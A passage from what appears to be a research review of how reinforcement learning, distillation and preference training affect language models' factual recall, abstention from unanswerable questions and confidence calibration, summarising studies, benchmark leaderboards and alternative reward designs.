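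They attribute the effect to reasoning more than to reinforcement learning, based on the two tool-use runs in the table. The runs shared their data, reward and settings, but only one required the model to reason before acting. The model in that run also learned much more, with its reward on the training task's validation set rising from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other run reached only 0.28. A model that has learned more about using tools might use them more often for that reason alone. Comparing the two runs at the same reward would separate these explanations.

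A general decline in following instructions is a less likely cause, because the model trained to reason about tools dropped only from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, a test of following basic instructions.

*PhantomBench* (2026) also found that reasoning models had higher hallucination rates overall on questions about things that do not exist. But raising one model's reasoning effort from low to medium lowered its rate, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the difference.

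### Recall with and without reasoning

Later comparisons on ordinary factual questions support Yao and colleagues' finding that fully trained reasoning models recall more. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested eight pairs of instruct and reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. Even when they prompted both models to explain their answers, the reasoning model was more accurate in every pair, by 0.2 to 13 points on PopQA and by 4 to 21 points on the meanings of medical codes.

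Much of the advantage on medical codes seems to come from how the models retrieve a code's meaning. A code such as 57.95 belongs to a group of related codes, which belongs to a chapter. Reasoning models tended to work down these levels, while instruct models tended to guess the meaning directly. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to follow the hierarchy, R1's lead over V3 shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. They note that the released models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so comparing them does not isolate its effect.

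Hybrid models can reason or answer immediately with the same weights, which allows a cleaner test of the reasoning itself. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B on two sets of 1,000 questions, most of which needed only one fact. Reasoning helped all three models on both sets.

Part of the benefit came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with this filler. Related facts also helped. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but got the answer right after listing the earlier kings. Giving the model a list of the facts from its reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed, improved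 recall more than filler of similar length.

The recalled facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a search-enabled model. On one question set, 41.4% of the traces containing only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those containing at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both false recollections and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. The gap was smaller but remained, which suggests that false recalled facts cause some of the wrong answers.

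Reasoning also helps more with facts the model has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that reasoning recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly, and only 5% to 15% of those it has not stored. But reasoning can replace a right answer with a wrong one, as *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found in Qwen3 models of several sizes.

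In newer models, the amount of reasoning may matter less. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' claims against simulated worlds, varied the reasoning budget on its grid-based test. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it. Sonnet's rate rose more on questions about cause and effect, from 19.7% to 27.1% at the largest budget. These tests cover facts within the simulation, so they are weak evidence about recall from training data.

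### Imitating another model's reasoning

Distilled models did worst in these studies. All five in Yao and colleagues' comparison lost accuracy, by 0.4 to 9.6 points averaged over the two benchmarks. The distilled models in the table of tool tests hallucinated far more than the instruct model.

One likely reason is the knowledge mismatch that affects SFT in general. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and its traces may contain facts that an 8-billion-parameter student has never learned, which would teach the student to guess. SFT may also damage the student's existing knowledge. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which SFT on mathematics harmed performance on general tasks, and others in which training on text the model had not written caused forgetting.

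Zhang and colleagues offer a third explanation, which is that the student model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B copied R1's language of self-correction without learning to search its memory as R1 does. They examined 40 of the student's wrong answers to questions about medical codes. In 80% of them, the model wrote phrases such as "wait", as if correcting itself, but never really abandoned its first guess. In the rest, it moved between several answers before choosing a wrong one. Because the sample contained only errors, it does not show how often the model did the same before giving a right answer.

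Qwen2.5 32B is the easiest base model for comparing distilled models with those trained with reinforcement learning, because several developers built different models on it. The trivia scores come from Yao and colleagues, and the medical code scores come from Zhang and colleagues, who asked every model to explain its answer.

| Version of Qwen2.5 32B | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Medical codes |
|---|---|---|---|
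| Base | 9.7% | 64.1% | 33.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only (DAPO) | 5.9% | 58.5% | not tested |
| Distilled from R1 | 7.4% | 63.0% | 38.0% |
| Instruct | not tested | not tested | 47.5% |
| Reasoning model | not tested | not tested | 51.3% |

On trivia, the distilled model did better than the model trained only with reinforcement learning, but on medical codes it did much worse than the reasoning model. In Li and Ng's tests, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same family, beat the distilled model on TruthfulQA by 23.2% to 19.7% but scored three to four points lower on the other two tests. These results don't support a general claim that either method produces more factual errors than the other.

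### Training from one starting model

To separate the effects of the methods, Zhang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 8B Instruct on the same questions with six objectives. They took facts from PopQA and estimated each fact's frequency in pretraining by counting how often its subject and answer occurred together in large text collections. The training questions were about facts with a count of zero, and the model had failed to answer them in three attempts. The test questions, which it had also failed to answer, were about frequent facts and different kinds of relation, so training could not simply teach the answers.

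| Training | Source of the training answers | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The reference answers | 0.96% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Sampled once, before training | 2.40% |
| | Sampled again for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO | Sampled once, before training | 3.37% |
| | Sampled again after each pass through the data | 7.69% |
| | Sampled again before every update | 10.1% |

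Training on fresh samples from the current model made the largest difference. When both methods used fresh samples, SFT on the correct ones did about as well as GRPO, so penalising wrong answers added little. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve access to facts a model has already stored, but the number of questions behind it is small. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 208 questions, of which ordinary SFT got 2 right and the best version of GRPO got 21.

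The test also could not show whether the model had forgotten any facts, because it included only questions the model had previously failed. Accuracy therefore started at zero and could only rise. The test did not separate false answers from abstentions either, although even the best version still failed about 90% of the questions.

Two later papers also found that reinforcement learning with factual rewards improves recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports an average relative gain of about 27% across three model families, on test questions that shared no facts with the training data. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that RLVR on factual questions can improve this.

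These experiments rewarded correct answers to factual questions, whereas most RLVR for reasoning models rewards mathematics and code. Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, but they tested for invented tools rather than recall. Their result is therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues'. Yin and colleagues' training made a model more likely to claim something it could not know, while Zhang and colleagues' training helped a model retrieve facts it knew.

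*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* proposes an experiment to isolate the effect of the reward. Every run would start from the same base checkpoint and be randomly assigned a reward, with several runs per reward. The data, computing budget and evaluation would stay fixed.

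## Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

A model may state more falsehoods after training because it has lost knowledge, or because it has stopped declining questions it can't answer. Researchers can tell these apart by making the model answer every question before and after training. If it gets the same share right both times, it has probably not lost knowledge, and any rise in false answers under normal prompting comes from declining less often.

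OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models, published by Kalai and colleagues in September 2025, come close to this test. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Share of SimpleQA questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, of questions answered | 76% | 54% |

Since o4-mini answered almost every question, its 24% is close to what it would score if it had to answer them all. The newer model would score at least 22% if it kept its current answers and guessed the rest. It therefore seems to recall about as many facts as o4-mini, and its much lower hallucination rate comes from declining to answer. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. OpenAI's earlier system card had slightly different figures for o4-mini, but the difference is far smaller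 than the gap between the two models.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

This is better than abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess that could be right beats "I don't know". With λ = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 3, only when it is more than 75% likely. The table shows the average score from answering.

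| Chance of being right | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Even a small penalty for wrong answers discourages wild guesses. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores worse on average than saying "I don't know" once the penalty exceeds 1/364 of a point.

A model can apply the threshold correctly only if its confidence is calibrated. If sharpening has raised its confidence to 0.9 on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it will answer them even when λ = 3 and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Overconfidence can therefore cause guessing even when the scoring rule discourages it.

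The usual RLVR reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score of 0. Suppose GRPO samples 16 replies to a question, of which two are right, ten are wrong and four are "I don't know". Each right answer has an advantage of +2.65, and each of the other 14 replies has an advantage of −0.38. The 12 attempts average +0.13, so training favours attempting the question over abstaining. If each wrong answer scored −1, the abstentions would have an advantage of +0.71 and the attempts would average −0.24.

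The model learns nothing from a group with no right reply, so GRPO directly discourages abstaining only on questions the model sometimes gets right. If the model also starts guessing at questions that have no answer, that must be a side effect of training on questions that have one.

### OpenAI's argument about benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Most report only accuracy, so a model that guesses ranks above an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. They argue that this gives developers who want a high rank a reason to build models that guess, but they don't claim that benchmarks directly cause hallucinations.

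"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks should penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, and give partial credit for appropriate uncertainty. Some exams for people already deduct marks for wrong answers. The paper argues that established benchmarks have to change, because adding a few new tests of uncertainty would achieve little while hundreds of existing ones still reward guessing.

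On SimpleQA, the scoring rule determines which model ranks higher. o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher if the penalty for each wrong answer is more than about 0.04 points. With λ = 1, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, so a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of zero.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the difference, because the two models may differ in pretraining, data and rewards. OpenAI also did not test whether changing benchmarks would change how a model behaves. But the derivation applies directly to RLVR, regardless of developers' motives, because RLVR's reward has the same form as accuracy scoring.

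### Abstention across the stages of Tülu 3

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models abstain when they should, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions leave out necessary information, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The other reasons for abstaining are that nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal opinion, or the user's intent is unclear.

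For three of the datasets, the researchers took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They count a reply as abstaining if the model declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions that required abstention where the model did abstain.

In tests of Tülu 3 checkpoints against their base model, Llama 3.1 8B, abstention generally improved through SFT and DPO for most kinds of question. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention recall dropped sharply during SFT. RLVR then reduced abstention. The results were consistent at 70 billion parameters, so they probably don't come from a quirk of one training run.

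Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that recall dropped during SFT because the training data contained few prompts with missing context. That would fit Kang and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions with the kind of reply found in its demonstrations. If nearly every word problem in the data has a full solution, the model learns to write a solution to anything that looks like a word problem. The drop after RLVR is expected, because that stage consisted of mathematics problems and checkable instructions, for which abstaining earned no reward.

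In the same series, high-confidence errors on factual questions increased at all three stages, including the two that mostly improved abstention. RLVR was the only stage that also worsened abstention. The two studies used different questions. Every question in the study of high-confidence errors had an answer, so a model could have become better at spotting unanswerable questions while becoming overconfident about answerable ones.

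Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If it misclassified 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two models would appear as about 15, so random errors would make a decline look smaller. Errors could create a false decline only if the judge made different errors on different models. The labelled sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it does not show how accurately the judge classifies replies from reasoning models.

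### Models trained on reasoning traces

In the benchmark's best-known result, reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the instruct models they were fine-tuned from. R1-Distill-Llama-70B was compared with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The models in each pair share the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining can't explain the decline.

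Both reasoning models learned from reasoning traces through SFT alone, so the 24% figure is evidence about imitation. The study's more relevant results for reinforcement learning are the fall after Tülu 3's RLVR stage and the scores of OpenAI's o1. On average, o1 did not abstain as well as GPT-4o, but it did better on two sets of questions with false assumptions. That comparison is weak because the two models may differ in many other ways.

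On the mathematics and science datasets, s1.1 solved more of the answerable problems than Qwen2.5 32B Instruct but abstained less on the unanswerable ones, so lost ability does not explain the fine-tuned models' decline in abstention. On unanswerable problems, s1.1 often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

Longer reasoning did not help either. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Accuracy rose with more tokens, but abstention stayed about the same on one set of unanswerable problems and fell on another. The distilled Llama model followed the same trend, but raising o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects. The researchers suspect that the cause is a reward that favours definite answers. Neither s1.1 nor the distilled model was trained with a reward, so this explanation could apply to them only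 indirectly, through the models that generated their reasoning traces.

Both models expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their final answers. When the judge also read the reasoning, it found more expressions of uncertainty but mistakenly flagged more answerable questions, especially for s1.1, which tends to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Some of the doubt is therefore a habit of style and doesn't necessarily show that the model noticed the question was missing information.

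A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly increasing unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But if an instruction can restore some abstentions, part of what the models lost was the tendency to abstain, and they could still recognise at least some of the questions that called for abstention.

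### Refusals before and after reinforcement learning

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested reinforcement learning more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

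The four models were tested on 600 math word problems with no answer (UMWP), 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware), and 246 altered competition problems (SUM). Refusal rates fell in all four models on all three tests. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The table shows refusal rates after training.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
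|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B (base) | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 1% | 0% |

One altered problem illustrates what the models did instead of refusing. In the original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version omits the detail that the numbers start from 1, so it has many solutions. After standard training, a model invented the premise that there were 18 numbers and correctly derived an answer of 37 from it.

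The evidence that reinforcement learning reduced refusals is fairly good, because each model is compared before and after one known stage of training. It also agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that GRPO on easier mathematics problems made the same Qwen2.5 7B Instruct model more likely to invent tools. In both cases, training on mathematics changed how the model handled impossible requests in other areas.

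Two things limit what one can conclude about the cause. The models refused fairly rarely even before reinforcement learning, so it worsened an existing weakness. Shi and colleagues also counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know" in the required format. A reply that explained why the problem was unsolvable would therefore count as guessing, whether it then gave a number or no final answer. AbstentionBench would probably have counted the reply with no final answer as abstaining. Abstention also fell under that broader definition after Tülu 3's RLVR stage, so the strict format is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

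The third limitation is that every problem in the standard training had an answer. The data alone could have led the models to always answer, and SFT on the same problems might have had the same effect. Refusals mostly recovered when the researchers replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing to answer them, but this changed both the data and the reward.

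### Current models

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that scores both knowledge and abstention, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics such as law, health and software. Their employer, Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, replaced it in October 2026 with a revised version of 3,000 questions. Models answer from memory, without tools. The leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

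$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator is every question the model didn't answer correctly. By this measure, o4-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA would be 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would be 33%. The leaderboard also reports a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. This corresponds to λ = 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

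The figures below come from the leaderboard, as of December 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The share of wrong answers, the scores for λ = 3, the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from the published figures, so rounding could shift them slightly.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score (λ = 1) | Score with λ = 3 |
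|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50%. All five are reasoning models, and their rates range from 4% to 57%, so reasoning training does not make guessing unavoidable. It may still affect how often models guess, because developers may have counteracted the effect with other training. We can't tell from the table, which has no versions of these models without reasoning training.

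The ranking depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Fable 5.2 leads by 13 points when a wrong answer cancels out one right answer. If a wrong answer cancelled out three, Fable and the two Gemini models would be about level, and Opus 5.5 would fall far behind. But the models were not answering under that rule, and they might decline to answer more often if a prompt explained it.

Models that guess less can also be less accurate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the older questions, reported nearly the same net score for Argon and GPT-6 Astra, 42 and 43. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and Argon 50%, but Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Argon's 15%. Argon may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly. Its hallucination rate on the new questions was 4%, so rates from the two versions are not comparable.

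Despite this trade-off, accuracy can rise while the hallucination rate falls. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, accuracy on the older questions rose by eight points and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%.

More reasoning effort doesn't consistently change the hallucination rate either. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Fable 5.2's published scores imply rates of 57% to 59% across its three highest settings.

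LFM3-1.7B, a very small model (about 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name), also did well on this measure, with the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues had argued that it can be easier for a small model to identify what it can't answer. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

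The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, can rise when a model improves. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and the other nine are partial answers or abstentions. If it learned the answer to one of the questions it now declines, its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%) without any new wrong answers. Anyone claiming that a new model hallucinates more by this measure therefore also has to check its share of wrong answers among all questions.

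Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) weighted accuracy on this test at 10% of its main model ranking and avoiding hallucination at a separate 5%. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed.

Scores have also risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, the score for declining every question. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67. Easier questions don't explain the rise, since models score about two points lower on average on the revised version. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates at the first release, but Google's Gemini models now have some of the lowest, and Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 50%.

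## Testing the cause by changing the training objective

The strongest way to show that a training objective causes a shift is to change the objective and nothing else. A researcher trains two copies of a model on the same data with the same algorithm, one with the ordinary objective and the other with an altered one. If only the first copy becomes overconfident, the difference in objective caused the overconfidence in that setting. Bereket and Leskovec ran this kind of test by removing GRPO's standard-deviation scaling.

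Such a result doesn't prove that the same objective caused the overconfidence of every released model, because those models had other data, starting points and amounts of training. Even if the altered objective fixes the overconfidence, it is weak evidence about the cause when the model was already overconfident and training a copy with the ordinary objective barely changed that.

### A limit on the DPO margin

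The ordinary DPO loss always favours a wider margin *m* between the preferred and rejected answers. Huang and colleagues added a ceiling, *C*, at which this pressure stops:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\min(\beta m,\ C)\right), \qquad C = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln V}$$

*H* is the entropy of the reference model's predictions for the prompt, and *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once β*m* exceeds the ceiling *C*, the loss is flat and the pair no longer affects training. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and about 2.8 when it spreads its probability equally over 20. At these two points, the slope of the ordinary loss has fallen to 4% and 11% of its initial value. The ceiling therefore removes a small gradient that would otherwise persist, which should matter mainly in long training runs.

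They repeated their ten-pass DPO training of Mistral 7B with the bounded loss, using the same data.

| Passes | High-confidence errors, ordinary → bounded | ECE, ordinary → bounded | Accuracy, ordinary → bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 → 1,591 | 0.282 → 0.279 | 47.6% → 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 → 1,612 | 0.324 → 0.291 | 46.8% → 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 → 1,559 | 0.391 → 0.332 | 43.8% → 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 → 1,480 | 0.410 → 0.363 | 42.9% → 47.6% |

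The bound reduced high-confidence errors by 35.3% after eight passes, but by only 2.4% after one. On a Llama 3.1 SFT model, ordinary DPO raised the number of these errors from 102 to 132, while bounded DPO lowered it to 94. The bound made little difference to Qwen3 8B, where ordinary DPO did not make the gap between the top logits grow uncontrollably. The bound did not appear to reduce general ability, since Mistral scored 62.7% on MMLU with it and 61.8% without it.

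This is good evidence that the unbounded loss adds high-confidence errors over many passes of training, but the evidence on calibration is weaker. Assuming both Mistral models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence after ten passes was the same, 0.84, and the whole difference in ECE came from accuracy. The bound kept more wrong answers below the 0.95 threshold and prevented a loss of accuracy, but on that assumption average confidence rose as much as with ordinary DPO.

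### A reward for honest confidence

The usual RLVR reward ignores confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence after each answer and used the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which is a proper loss.

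Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The second term on the right is zero only when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right as its confidence. The reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the earlier example, where A is right for 60% of the questions and B for the rest, the rewards are as follows.

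| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |

Log loss is also proper, but it could not replace the Brier score here because its penalties have no limit. Under log loss, answering A at 60% confidence would earn an average of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

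Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table shows the calibration of stated confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
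|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Brier-score reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier-score reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and accuracy was 72.7% instead of 72.9%. On datasets unlike the mathematics training data, however, accuracy was 1.6 points lower and ECE was still 0.25.

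The model trained with the Brier-score reward was also prompted to analyse its uncertainty, but the prompt explains little of the difference in calibration. The same prompt lowered the ordinary RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34, and the Brier-trained model's ECE was just 0.09 even without the analysis.

Most of the overconfidence that the new reward removed was already there before reinforcement learning. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that the base model's stated confidence averaged about 93%, and that ordinary RLVR raised it to almost 100%. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of reward strongly affects how well calibrated a model's stated confidence is after training, but that the ordinary reward increased overconfidence only slightly.

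### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the Brier-score reward, it reached 32.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% with ordinary GRPO. They attribute such losses to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration, which are the directions in which training would change the network to improve each one.

Suppose a model has two approaches to a problem. With the first, it is right 60% of the time and states a confidence of 0.95. With the second, it is right 50% of the time and states 0.65. Using the second approach more often brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it also lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions if the model is overconfident on average and its more confident responses are more often right.

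The proof covers a single training step and assumes that the accuracy the confidence should match is fixed, so it doesn't show that the goals conflict in the end. The model could keep using the first approach and learn to state a confidence of 0.60, which would earn it the highest possible Brier-score reward.

Their remedy is to reward different tokens for different things. The reasoning and the answer earn a reward for correctness. The stated number earns −|*c* − *t*|, where the target *t* is a weighted average of whether this answer was right and what share of the group's answers were right. Training then applies each reward only to its own tokens. These are the averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

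| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO with the Brier-score reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| The same method without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

ECE was 0.128 with separate rewards, compared with 0.435 before reinforcement learning and 0.372 after ordinary GRPO. Separate rewards did not reduce accuracy relative to GRPO, which reached 60.4% when the model did not have to state its confidence.

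The last two rows are good evidence that the separation helped this method. But the Brier-score reward achieved almost the same ECE without it, and lowered average accuracy by less than one point relative to GRPO with stated confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with all three objectives and found no loss of accuracy on mathematics, with 64.2% for ordinary RLVR, 65.3% for the Brier-score reward and 64.7% for separate rewards. The conflict may slow training in some settings, but it is not inevitable.

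The reward for the stated number also isn't proper, because it uses the absolute error. If the model always answers A in the running example, every group is entirely right or entirely wrong. The target is then 1 for 60% of the questions and 0 for the rest. At a stated confidence of *c*, the average error is 0.6 − 0.2*c*, which is lowest when *c* is 100%. The method's good results must therefore come from questions where the model's answers vary or where it can partly tell when it is wrong.

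### Where stated confidence starts

A new reward can only reinforce confidence levels that the model states. Wang and colleagues examined three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. The stated levels clustered at a few high values, even for wrong answers. They prove that the training pressure on each confidence level is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 40% confidence once in 1,000 answers, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 answers contain that level.

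This may explain why the Brier-score reward lowered ECE in their Qwen3 8B run but did not raise AUROC. The model could improve its average calibration by moving between a few common numbers without learning which of its answers were wrong.

Their solution is to add an SFT stage before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the average of two values: the share of the 50 answers that were correct, and a 1 if that particular answer was correct or a 0 if it was not. They then balanced the examples so that every confidence level was equally common, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct answers. This changes the starting point and the data but not the reinforcement learning objective. With the Brier-score reward, the added stage lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC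 from 0.824 to 0.863.

The SFT stage also reduced ECE on mathematics without any reinforcement learning, from 0.344 to 0.142, about as low as the Brier-score reward achieved on its own. Since SFT can correct the overconfidence about as well as a new reward, the new reward's success doesn't show that the old reward caused the overconfidence. However, SFT generalised less well, lowering AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612 on general-knowledge and reasoning tasks.

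### Stated numbers and sampled answers

Better calibration of a model's stated confidence does not necessarily mean better calibration of its token probabilities. With the Brier-score reward, the best policy in the running example is to answer A every time and state a confidence of 60%, which is perfectly calibrated. But all the samples agree and the answer's token probability is close to 1, so ECE measured from either sample agreement or token probability is 0.40, the same as after ordinary RLVR.

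*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training with the Brier-score reward. The model's stated confidence varied between responses that gave the same answer, and did not track how often its samples agreed. Wang and colleagues report that their SFT stage also improved calibration measured by token probabilities and by agreement between samples, so the measures can improve together. However, that result concerns the added SFT, not the Brier-score reward alone.

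Yu and colleagues instead base part of the reward directly on agreement between samples. In each GRPO group, a right answer earns extra reward for matching the other samples, and a wrong answer earns extra for differing from them. Suppose the right answer is Paris, and a group of eight samples contains four answers of Paris, three of Lyon and one of Nice. Each Paris answer matches three of the other seven and earns an extra 3/7. Each Lyon answer differs from five and earns an extra 5/7, while the Nice answer differs from all seven and earns an extra 1. Training therefore makes right answers more uniform and wrong answers more varied, so low agreement becomes a sign of error.

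The ordinary correctness reward has to remain, because the extra reward alone would score Nice higher than Paris. Even with both rewards, Nice would score higher if the extra reward counted more than 1.75 times as much as correctness.

They trained three models on HotpotQA and measured ECE on four question-answering datasets, with confidence based on agreement.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | With the agreement reward |
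|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

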